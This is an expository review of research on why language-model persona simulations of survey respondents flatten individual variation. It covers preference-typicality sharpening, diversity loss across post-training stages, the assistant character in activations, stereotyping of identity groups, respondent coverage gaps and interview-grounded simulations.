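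Language models are trained to predict the next token, and they do best at this when their probabilities match how often people give each answer. If nurses disagree about a question, a model trained perfectly in this way would reproduce their disagreement when sampled at a temperature of 1. Ziaei suggests that the training objective itself pulls models towards the average answer for a description, but that would be true of a model trained to make a single numerical guess with the smallest squared error. The extra sameness in language models must therefore have another cause, such as imperfect learning, later training or the way the software picks an answer.

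## Why the model fills the gap with its default answer

When a description says little about a person, something else has to settle the rest of the answer. A common account treats the model's default answer as a prior, meaning what one would expect before seeing any evidence, and the persona as evidence that updates it. In the simplest version, the model's answer is a weighted average:

answer = (1 − w) × default answer + w × what the persona suggests

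Suppose the default answer on climate worry is 50 out of 100, which is also the human average. The nurse's persona suggests 80 and the teacher's suggests 30. If the persona gets a weight of w = 0.2, the model answers 56 for the nurse and 46 for the teacher, so a difference of 50 points shrinks to 10.

A small w is the right response to weak evidence, so an answer close to the default doesn't by itself show that the model updated too little. Checking this requires comparing the model's answers with those of real people like the nurse. If all the people for whom the model answers 56 actually average 65, it should have moved further from the default, whereas an average of 52 would mean it moved too far.

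On this test, the twins' answers in the mega-study were too far from the average twin's. By the rough calculation given earlier, they varied about three times as much as the best predictions would have, so a twin 10 points above the average twin represents someone only about 3 points above the average person. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model just needs to give the persona more weight.

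Yet the model also left information in the records unused, as the earlier comparison with a regression suggested. Ahn and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 explained 0.10 percent of the variance in people's deviations with no personal information, 2.19 percent with demographics and 4.44 percent with the full record. The regression explained 9.00 percent, but it also learned from other participants' answers. The two results are compatible if the model gives some facts too much weight and others too little.

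Party affiliation is one of the facts that models weight too heavily. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of respondents to American surveys. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in the models' answers as in people's. The highest figure came from GPT-6.1 Sol, which the researchers queried in October 2026. A single weight w is therefore too simple, because each fact in a persona has its own weight.

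*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measures updating more directly, by tracking how surprising text written in a role is to a model whose prompt doesn't mention the role. Surprise is high for the opening tokens, then falls over the next several dozen towards the level of a model whose prompt states the role. The paper interprets this as a Bayesian update away from the assistant character. For example, if the odds of the role against the assistant start at 1 to 99, and each token is twice as likely under the role, seven tokens bring the odds to 128 to 99. The curve fits that account, but surprise would also fall in any model that adapts to the text it has read, whether or not it starts from an assistant prior.

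### How preference ratings can sharpen a distribution

Post-training could narrow the range of a model's answers even if the base model matched people's answers exactly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that part of this narrowing comes from the people who rate responses, who prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better. They call this preference typicality bias.

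Their derivation starts with the reward that a response y earns during training. Let p(y) be the base model's probability of the response, which serves as a measure of how typical it is, and let α be the strength of the bias:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p(y)

Training then looks for probabilities that earn a high reward, with a penalty of strength β for departing from the base model. This problem has an exact solution:

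p*(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Since exp(α log p(y)/β) equals p(y) to the power α/β, substituting the reward gives

p*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

The last factor is the same for all equally good responses, so training raises their base-model probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them to add up to 1. If α is twice β, the power is 3. A 60/40 choice then becomes 77/23 (0.216 against 0.064 before rescaling). A 90/10 choice becomes 99.9/0.1, so an answer that one person in ten would give almost disappears.

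The algebra is correct, but the size of the effect in real models is uncertain. To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct and checked whether the more typical response got a higher rating for helpfulness. It did, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model they used to measure typicality. But typical wording may also be clearer, which could explain some of the higher ratings. The estimates also use probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response, so they can't be inserted directly to find the exponent for a particular model. The ratings also don't show whether variety would return in a model trained without this preference.

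Sharpening can make personas more or less alike. Suppose a question has two options, and the probability of "worried" is 0.70 for the nurse and 0.55 for the teacher. Raising each option's probability to the power of 3 and rescaling so they sum to 1 changes these to 0.93 and 0.65, so the gap grows from 15 points to 28. But if the software always picks the most likely answer, both personas answer "worried" every time. A third person with a probability of 0.45 always gives the opposite answer, despite being closer to the teacher than the nurse is.

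Extreme sharpening removes differences between people on the same side of the halfway point and exaggerates differences between people on opposite sides. This would explain how a model can make groups too different and their members too similar. In one of Bang and colleagues' surveys, GPT-6.1 Sol's gap between Democrats and Republicans was 2.2 times the human gap, while its spread within each party was 41 percent of the human spread. When the researchers sharpened the answers that another model, Qwen3.8-27B, gave for ordinary personas, the personas in each party all ended up with that party's most common pattern of answers.

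### Where training loses variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures the variety of outputs after each stage of training in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish the intermediate versions. The developers train the models first on example responses, then on preferences, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. The family includes "Think" models, which learn to write out their reasoning before answering, "Instruct" models, which answer directly, and "RL-Zero" models, which skip the first two stages.

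The table shows how much the variety in meaning among 16 responses to the same prompt changes at each stage. Each change is a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Models | Example responses | Preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

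Preference ratings can't be the main cause in the Think models, which lost most of their variety before preference training began. Karouzos and colleagues think the earlier training on example responses caused the loss because those responses came from only two teacher models. The Instruct models started from the narrowed Think version and regained some variety when trained on examples from more sources. These results are strong evidence that training on examples affects variety, but weaker evidence that the number of teachers is the reason, since the two sets of examples also differed in other ways.

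Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, because a base model's varied answers include many wrong ones. But variety also fell in story writing, where there are no wrong answers to remove. The base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 different ones, and the final models' to about 2.6. A judge model still preferred the final models' stories more than 97 percent of the time. The Think model's vocabulary became more varied while its stories became more alike in meaning.

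Karouzos and colleagues also blocked the Think models' written reasoning. This lowered accuracy on many tasks but did not restore variety. They conclude that changes made after training can't fix the problem on their own. Removing the reasoning isn't enough evidence for that conclusion, because other prompts might still draw out more variety.

### Post-training and predictions of people

Binz and colleagues also measured how well models predict people, which matters because less variety does not necessarily mean worse predictions. On Psych-201, the collection of experiment transcripts in which personal facts made almost no difference, base models predicted people's responses better than their post-trained versions in nearly every comparison. The average disadvantage was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models.

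| Model generation | Disadvantage of the instruction-trained version (d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Even 0.16 is below the usual threshold for a small effect, but the growth is notable because the base models were improving over the same period. Newer post-training seems to move models further from human behavior.

Greater determinism can't fully explain why post-trained models are worse at matching people's answers. People are inconsistent, so a model that is too sure of one answer may predict them poorly. But Binz and colleagues counted how often each model's likeliest answer matched the person's, and this accuracy fell after post-training. If post-training only made models more deterministic, their likeliest answers would stay the same and accuracy would not fall.

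Typicality bias can't fully explain the same result. It raises probabilities to a power, which never changes which answer is most likely, so something else in post-training must change the order of the answers. One candidate is the reward for being correct, because a model trained to reason correctly may lose the ability to predict people's mistakes. This could explain why the disadvantage was largest in reasoning and language experiments.

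Using a base model would not solve the persona problem, because personal facts helped base models no more than they helped models with further training. Further training does not always hurt. A model fine-tuned on human responses from experiments predicted people better on new tasks.

### Similar defaults in different models

Switching to another company's model may not bring much variety either. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. In 79 percent of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page.

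These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar responses score when they express different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest average between models, and between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains after accounting for this baseline.

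The content of the responses is also repetitive. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample from 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of the metaphors compared time to a river. But people have made this comparison since antiquity, and neither team has a usable human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses but stopped because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or training on other models' outputs could explain the similarity between models, but they don't establish the cause. Their requests contained no personas, so the study shows that models have similar defaults but not how much a persona would change them.

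### The assistant character inside the model

The default may also be a character that the model has learned to play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in three open models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They had each model answer 240 questions in up to 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, then averaged the activations for each role and for the model's ordinary answers. They call the difference between the ordinary average and the average across roles the Assistant Axis, which is a direction in the model's internal space.

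This direction closely matched the main way the roles differed. The ordinary assistant was at one extreme, near roles such as consultant and reviewer.

The researchers then changed the models' activations, which makes this one of the few causal tests. They gave the models roles close to the assistant, such as economist, and asked questions like "Where did you come from?" Under the economist prompt, Qwen 3 32B's normal answer was that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant, its answer was that it was born in São Paulo. When they pushed further, the models' responses often became mystical and theatrical.

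The assistant character therefore limits role-play in these models, but weakening it did not give the model any facts about a real person. The model replaced a true answer about Alibaba with an invented birthplace.

Part of the assistant character comes from the base model. When Lu and colleagues pushed two base models towards the assistant end, the models more often completed "My job is to" with descriptions of therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Post-training seems to have built the assistant partly out of these human types. *Many Are My Names* (2026) finds internal features that shift a model between assistant and role-play, and suggests that the same mechanism separates the assistant from story writing.

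*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a more relevant test for imitation. A model played students in math tutoring sessions, and a judge model scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for its similarity to a real student's. The researchers pushed the first model's activations towards a direction they had found for human users of chatbots.

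Without a student profile, changing the activations to remove some of the assistant's manner raised similarity from 2.61 to 2.73. With a profile of the student's writing style, the strongest change lowered similarity from 3.49 to 3.20 and made the assigned traits less distinct. The result was a generic confused student, who expressed doubt in 57 percent of messages, compared with 34 percent for real students. In a separate comparison, adding a full profile to the prompt raised similarity from 2.57 to 3.43, far more than any change to the activations did.

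### Temperature and competing instructions

Temperature is the easiest explanation to test, because anyone who can change the setting can rerun the same prompts. In principle, raising it could exactly reverse the sharpening of a survey answer. A temperature of 3 raises probabilities to the power of one third, which would turn a 77/23 split back into 60/40. But a higher temperature can't restore the order of the answers if that has changed, and it also makes bad answers more likely.

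Studies differ on whether raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that a higher temperature spread out the models' answers in a business experiment and brought them closer to the human distribution. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), three temperature settings produced almost the same averages and spread. This is likely when the model is already nearly certain of its answer. For example, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 changes a 99/1 choice only to 96/4. Decoding settings therefore contribute to sameness in some cases, but they did not cause it in the 2026 study.

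It is less clear how often other instructions outweigh the persona. The captions and moral dilemmas described earlier fit this explanation but do not test it. Lu and colleagues found that in long conversations without assigned personas, the user's latest message strongly predicted how assistant-like the next response would be. Technical questions and clearly defined tasks kept responses assistant-like, while emotional disclosures made them less so. A survey question with five fixed options looks like a clearly defined task, so the format may pull the model back towards its default. This is only an inference, and testing it would require asking the same persona the same question in different formats.

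### Variety without individuals

Zhang and colleagues increase variety by asking the model for several responses at once, each with its probability. This method, which they call verbalized sampling, made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as with a direct request and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Much of that variety evidently survives post-training.

The method may not depend on the stated probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for many answers in one list did about as well. Schaeffer and colleagues also increased measured variety by rewording the request, and the largest increase came from telling the model to be a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea appeared less often, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

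When imitating a specific person, these methods have the same limitation as a random draw from a group, because even a list of answers with perfect probabilities doesn't show which answer a particular nurse would give. Correcting the answers afterwards doesn't help either. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) describes an adjustment that brings the distribution's shape closer to the human one but leaves the expected answer unchanged, so it adds no information about any individual.

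Bang and colleagues tried to make simulated people's answers more varied with a higher temperature, instructions to avoid stereotypes, and invented backstories. They then compared two independent answers from each simulated person to test whether the added variety reflected stable differences between them. On Qwen3.8-27B, retest agreement was only 33 to 59 percent of the level real respondents reached after ten days. Much of the variety was therefore noise, and the same simulated nurse could be worried about the climate in one run and unconcerned in the next.

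The researchers' own method gives each simulated person a fixed set of extra characteristics, including an interest in politics, some values and disagreements with their party on particular issues. This raised retest agreement to 95 percent of the human level and made the relationships between answers more realistic. But the software picks these characteristics at random, without using the real respondent's answers. If the nurse disagrees with her party about guns, the simulated nurse will share that view only by chance.

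## Stereotypes and types in place of individuals

A model given only a few facts about someone often answers as a typical member of that person's group. Its simulated people may then differ too little within each group and too much between groups. GPT-6.1 Sol made both errors when it simulated Democrats and Republicans for Bang and colleagues.

In the table, three nurses and three teachers rate their worry about the climate from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented.

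| | Nurses | Teachers | Gap between averages | Range within a group | Variance explained by occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 40, 60, 80 | 20, 40, 60 | 20 | 40 | 27% |
| Simulation A | 66, 69, 72 | 28, 31, 34 | 38 | 6 | 98% |
| Simulation B | 49, 52, 55 | 45, 48, 51 | 4 | 6 | 40% |

Simulation A makes both errors. They cancel out in the total spread, so its six answers have the same standard deviation as the real ones, about 19.

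In Simulation B, the groups are too similar to each other, and so are the people within each group. Occupation still explains a larger share of the variance than it does among the real people, because the differences within groups have shrunk more than the gap between groups. A high share of explained variance therefore doesn't prove that a model exaggerates group differences.

### Caricature and flattening

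Early work on the problem called it caricature. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) used a 1975 definition, under which a caricature makes its subject recognizable by exaggerating what sets the subject apart. They had GPT-4 write online comments as 15 personas on 30 pairs of topics, then tested the comments for recognizability and exaggeration.

For recognizability, they trained a classifier to tell a persona's comments from those of an unspecified "person". For exaggeration, they compared each set of comments with two extremes, which were comments on the topic without a persona and comments by the persona without a topic. If s is a text's average similarity to the words typical of the persona as opposed to the topic, the score is

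exaggeration = (s − s_topic only) / (s_persona only − s_topic only)

A score near 1 means the comments are mostly about being that kind of person. For example, when the topic was computers and electronics, GPT-4's nonbinary persona wrote about LGBTQ+ identity and activism. Caricature scores were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas and for broad topics such as health, and lower for more specific topics.

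The score is calculated without any human text, so it measures exaggeration relative to how GPT-4 portrays each group. It also misses some stereotypes. When given no topic, the persona of a woman praised her new vacuum cleaner, yet women had some of the lowest caricature scores.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models from 2023, including GPT-4, with people. They recruited 3,200 Americans across 16 identities, based on race, gender, age and disability, and collected 100 free-text answers per group to questions such as what life is like for a member of that group. Other participants, from outside the group, answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then tested whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders'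 imitations.

Four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each type of persona. On the question about life in America, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 comparisons for personas with impaired vision, 16 for nonbinary personas and 23 for White personas. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it could not fully see the crowds at the border. When judging whether a message was toxic, the models showed no tendency to be closer to the outsiders' imitations.

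According to the researchers, this happens because online text rarely states its author's identity. The words "a blind person", for example, mostly appear in text about blind people, which anyone might have written. In a test that supports this explanation, models prompted with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually wrote more like Black participants than models told to be a Black man did.

Almost every model was also less varied than people on almost every measure. Across 100 responses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five points on a scale that summarized the answers. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its text incoherent, and its ideas were still less varied than people's. The researchers attribute this lack of variety to training that rewards likely text, but as explained earlier, a model trained perfectly in that way would reproduce people's disagreements.

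Demographic labels may be unnecessary if the aim is only variety. On three further questions, the models gave at least as wide a range of answers when the prompt instead included an astrological sign, a personality type or a few random facts, such as having a cat named George.

### How the wording changes the stereotype

The name test suggests that wording matters, and Lutz and colleagues tested this more systematically. They combined the three ways of addressing the model with three ways of indicating race and gender, and used the resulting nine types of prompt for 15 groups on five open models.

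Researchers counted the words that appeared significantly more often in one group's self-descriptions than in those of a White or male reference group. Typical examples were "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for most non-White groups. Surnames and the interview format led to the fewest such words in all five models, and usually to more varied texts.

The wording of the prompt had an especially strong effect on which language the model used. When OLMo-2-32B received English prompts such as "Think of a Hispanic woman", 98.8 percent of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas were not in English. When the prompt instead had an interviewer ask for the same facts, all of them were in English.

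Less stereotyped text did not always come with more accurate opinions. For OLMo-2-7B, the model that matched Americans' survey answers best, the interview format reduced the average distance to the human distributions from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt stated race and gender outright. Random answers would score 0.25. Using surnames made no clear difference.

Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B did worse than random answers on this measure. Llama often identified a group's majority opinion correctly, but in 88 percent of cases it gave a single option a probability above 0.999, which left almost none for the opinions of other members.

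### Groups too far apart or too close together

Researchers disagree about whether models exaggerate differences between groups or shrink them. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gave four Claude and Llama models the demographics of respondents to an American survey and an international one. Political views explained about 10 percent of the variance in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variance in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5 percent and up to 67 percent.

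Those are extreme cases. For the median combination of American question and group, the models' share was about 3 to 10 percentage points above the human one, and part of that could come from too little variety within groups, as in Simulation B. But Chen and colleagues also measured the gaps between groups directly. The models made the gap between the highest and lowest groups two to four times too large, and picked the wrong group as the highest in at least half of cases. These gaps are probably somewhat overstated, because the models answered for only about 100 people per question, and small samples tend to widen the gap between the highest and lowest of several groups.

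Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found that models understated the differences between groups. They gave eleven open models 15 facts about each respondent and eight of that person's earlier answers, using an American survey on economic inequality and another on national identity. Across all pairs of groups whose real answers clearly differed by at least 5 percentage points, the models' differences were typically only about a fifth as large as the real ones. A regression given the same information and trained on other respondents' answers recovered 74 percent of the typical difference in the first survey and 55 percent in the second.

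The models reversed some differences between groups. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but in seven of the eleven models, atheists were more likely to say so. In the inequality survey, the median model reproduced 76 percent of the differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22 percent of those in attitudes. Stronger models did better, but even the best of them, including commercial ones, reproduced only about 60 percent of all the differences in that survey, compared with 82 percent for the regression.

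Differences in what the studies measured help reconcile these results. Wang, Shan and Ku counted only differences that exist among people, so a model could invent others without affecting their score, while Chen and colleagues' measures included invented ones. The effect also seems to depend on the group. The most exaggerated differences in Chen and colleagues' study were political, which fits the excessive weight that models give to party, while the most flattened ones in Wang, Shan and Ku's study were religious and ethnic. A model may have a strong stereotype for some groups and a weak or wrong one for others.

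Simulated group differences can still be useful. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports that simulated respondents agreed with each other more than people did, but their answers still predicted which questions would divide groups, and in which direction, for three of the four group divisions tested.

A model can also get a group difference right while using little information about the individuals in the group. Wang, Shan and Ku tested this by keeping each respondent's eight answers in the prompt but swapping in another person's demographic record. Real people with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own investments outside retirement accounts than those earning $30,000 to $50,000. In the median model, the difference was 51 points when the researchers grouped the model's answers by the incomes stated in the prompts, but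 2 points when they grouped the same answers by the respondents' real incomes.

A model can reasonably use the income it is given, and the regression also followed the false records, but it made more use of the eight real answers than the models did. When its predictions were sorted by people's real attributes, they still reproduced 27 percent of the group differences in the inequality survey, compared with 12 percent for the median model. This fits the mega-study's finding that twins with a full record answered much like twins with only demographics.

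### Combinations of answers that fit nobody

The comparisons so far have taken one question at a time, which can miss combinations of answers that fit nobody, such as being an atheist and praying daily. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) introduced a measure called the respondent coverage gap to detect this problem.

They treat each respondent as a point defined by 100 answers. The distance between two respondents is their average difference across the questions. For each real person, the researchers find the nearest simulated respondent, then take the 95th percentile of these distances, so that 95 percent of people have a simulated neighbor at least that close. They divide this by the same figure for the distance to the nearest other real person:

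coverage gap = D₉₅(person to nearest simulated respondent) / D₉₅(person to nearest other person)

If the two distances were 0.25 and 0.20, the gap would be 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25. Dividing by the human distance is necessary because even real people rarely have a close match on 100 questions. A second sample of people should score about 1, and it did.

Another measure, the off-support ratio, replaces the numerator with the distance from each simulated respondent to the nearest real person. It shows whether the simulated respondents are unlike any real person.

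The researchers used American respondents from the World Values Survey (WVS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES). They compared 100 people with 100 simulated respondents at a time, all with the same demographic attributes, and averaged the results over hundreds of such groups.

| Source of respondents | WVS coverage gap | WVS off-support | ANES coverage gap | ANES off-support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
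| Second human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Independent sampling | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.20 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.35 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.35 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.28 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.85 |

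Independent sampling draws each answer separately from the frequencies of human answers, so it ignores any link between praying and believing in God. A Gaussian copula also draws from those frequencies but preserves the correlations between pairs of questions. All six models covered the real respondents less well than either method did.

Both methods had an advantage because they were fitted to the same people used to score them. To see how much the frequencies mattered, the researchers adjusted the models' answers to match the human frequencies on every question. This reduced the models' coverage gaps on the WVS to between 1.13 and 1.15, slightly better than independent sampling but still well behind the copula. Wrong frequencies therefore explain part of the problem, and unrealistic combinations of answers explain much of the rest. Bang and colleagues cite a similar result by Lukauskas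 and Šarkauskaitė, in which a copula without a language model matched the best simulated respondents.

The models failed in two ways. Llama-3.3-70B's simulated respondents on the WVS were closer to some real person than real people are to each other, but they left many people without a close match. Kumagae and Kaneko call this clustering around typical profiles contraction. Qwen3.5-9B's simulated respondents on the ANES instead gave combinations of answers unlike any real person's. Both models had large coverage gaps, so the gap alone doesn't show which problem a model has.

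Varying the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 changed each model's coverage gap by at most 0.033, but higher temperatures moved the simulated respondents further from real ones. Larger models and more reasoning led to more contraction. On the ANES, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than independent sampling but worse than the copula.

Generating more simulated respondents narrows the coverage gap slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 people, three open models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while independent sampling had reached 1.00. By a rough extrapolation, the models would need at least half a million simulated respondents to reach 1.00.

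Even a score of 1 would not mean that a model had imitated anyone, because the second human sample scored 1 without containing any of the people it was compared with.

### The same person in different situations

A real person also behaves differently in different situations. The nurse may be anxious when she posts about her health and cheerful when she posts about gardening. *Personas Are Not People* tests whether personas change in this way, using the Chameleon dataset that Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) built in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*. The dataset contains posts by 1,667 Reddit users, with three posts per user in different forums, and each post is scored on personality and other traits. It is unrelated to *The Chameleon's Limit*, the study of persona collapse.

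In the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played each user in the same three forums. One version used a fixed persona based on the user's scores for values, motivation and attitudes to risk. Another added the name of the forum. A third gave the model a state that changed with the forum, such as "Quiet Withdrawn". The table shows how much of the variation in five personality traits came from differences between people, and how well each version matched the user's own reactions to particular forums.

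| | Variation between people | Person-specific correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 1% | |
| Fixed persona | 91% | 0.026 |
| Fixed persona and forum name | 80% | 0.025 |
| State that changes with the forum | 29% | 0.004 |

A persona can be stable and still contain almost nothing specific to the person. Suppose a nurse's anxiety score is 80 in a health forum and 40 in a gardening forum, while a teacher's is 40 in the health forum and 80 in the gardening forum. Both average 60, so all the variation is within each person. If the model gives the nurse 70 in both forums and the teacher 50 in both, all of its variation is between people. Each persona is consistent, but the model's scores show a difference in average anxiety that doesn't exist and leave out how each person's anxiety changes with the forum.

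The person-specific correlation measures those reactions. It starts from what remains of a score after removing the person's average and the forum's average:

remainder = score − person's average − forum's average + overall average

The nurse's remainder is +20 in the health forum and −20 in the gardening forum, and the teacher's is −20 in the health forum and +20 in the gardening forum. The fixed personas' remainders are all zero. The actual test also removed reactions typical of people with similar traits, so only reactions specific to the individual counted. Giving the simulated users a state that changed with the forum made them less rigid, but it did not make them react more like the people they represented.

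The contrast between 91 percent and 1 percent is probably exaggerated. The human scores come from software that infers personality from a post, whereas the simulated users rated themselves directly. Harry and colleagues scored the posts by two methods, and the two scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06. Their paper reported that 26 to 28 percent of the variation was between people, but that was before the correction for having only three posts per person. By a simple calculation, three unrelated posts per person could produce about 25 percent, because people's averages would still differ by chance. The 1 percent therefore reflects how little these scores reveal more than how changeable people are. By comparison, the repeated survey answers discussed earlier were 61 percent stable.

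Noise also limits the test of individual reactions. Even a perfect simulation would score well below 1, and the test cannot reliably detect correlations below about 0.04, so the near-zero results do not rule out a small amount of person-specific signal in any of the three versions.

A second test in *Personas Are Not People* avoids the noisy post scores by using a published survey in which 829 Black Americans each rated one of four advertisements for a clinical trial. An ad about managing blood pressure tended to do worse, relative to an ad about contributing to science, among people who trusted or distrusted the health care system than among those in between. Fixed personas that stated a level of trust gave ratings close to 2 for distrust, 3 for neutrality and 4 for trust, almost regardless of the ad. The small differences that remained between ads matched the direction of the human pattern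 on five of six comparisons, but on none after the researchers added one neutral sentence about the ad's theme.

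## Longer profiles, survey records and interviews

If a model imitates a general type of person because a short description contains little information about the individual, the obvious remedy is to provide more. A researcher can add attributes to the persona, the person's answers to hundreds of survey questions, or a transcript of the person talking about their life. Studies disagree about how much these additions improve the model's imitation of the person.

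### Two hours with an interviewer

The most encouraging results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The study first used GPT-4o, and its current version uses Claude Opus 5.5. In the summer of 2024, 1,052 American adults each talked with an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer asked 99 scripted questions and about 82 follow-up questions of its own per person. It began by asking for the participant's life story and later asked about family, health, money, race, politics and the police. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

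The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also took a 44-item personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

Claude predicted each person's answers from five inputs. One was a list of the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Another was a paragraph in which participants described themselves as they might to a stranger. The others were the person's survey answers, the interview transcript, and both together. When the input included survey answers, the researchers removed the questions Claude had to predict, and for personality they removed every item on the same trait. They also dropped 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated an interview question, which left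 150.

In the table, survey accuracy is the share of answers that match exactly. Personality error is on a scale from 1 to 5, and game error is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the answers | Survey accuracy | Personality error | Game error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 35% | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Most common or average answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Claude, self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
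| Claude, demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Claude, survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Claude, interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Claude, survey answers and interview | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

With a short description, Claude did hardly better than a rule that gives everyone the same answer. With the interview and the survey answers, it beat that rule by 13.5 percentage points and closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographics-only score and people's agreement with their own answers on a retest. The models in Ahn and colleagues' four datasets did not beat such a rule.

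The self-written paragraphs read like descriptions of real individuals. In one example, a 20-year-old New Yorker likes sports, nature and new restaurants and values time with family. A reader gets a clear impression of this person but learns almost nothing about their views on military spending or the courts.

The 2024 version of the study became known for a figure of 85 percent, which was the accuracy of the interview-based predictions divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers when retested. It was not the share of answers the model got right. On the same scale, giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75 percent. The current paper improves on this by reporting the raw accuracy and the baseline together. After designing the study and collecting the data, three of the researchers founded a company that develops simulations of people.

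The paper's main score for personality is a correlation across each person's five traits, which was 0.73 with demographics and 0.86 with the interview and survey answers. As with other correlations across questions, a model can score higher by predicting the typical profile. With demographics, Claude's error was the same as if it had predicted the average for everyone. With the interview, the correlation was 0.83 across traits and 0.56 across people, compared with 0.86 for the retest. The 0.56 is still evidence that the interview helps to tell people apart.

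Existing survey data can describe a population better than simulated people can. Park and colleagues found that the public 2022 General Social Survey was closer to their participants' distribution of answers than any of the simulations were. But the survey's most common answers matched individuals' answers only 56.3 percent of the time. Simulated people are therefore of little use to a pollster whose question is already in a public survey, though the interviews may help a lot in predicting individual answers.

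### How an interview helps

Sometimes the interview transcript contains the answer to a survey question. For example, the survey asks whether participants have a job, and a participant might tell the interviewer, when asked about their health, that they are too ill to work. The model then only has to find that passage. The researchers call this direct retrieval.

In other cases the model has to infer the answer. The survey also asks whether participants have a supervisor at work. If a participant never mentions one but says they are enrolled in school, the model can reason that a full-time student probably has no job and therefore no supervisor. This inference is probably right, but not certain, because many students have jobs. One participant had been on disability for about 17 years, which was stronger evidence for the same answer.

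To find out how often each of these was possible, the researchers had Claude check 200 transcripts against the 150 survey questions. On average, a transcript stated the answer to 10.5 percent of the questions and implied the answer to another 31 percent. Stated and implied answers together covered 72 percent of the questions about how people describe themselves and 70 percent of those about facts and behavior, but only 24 percent of those about social and moral attitudes.

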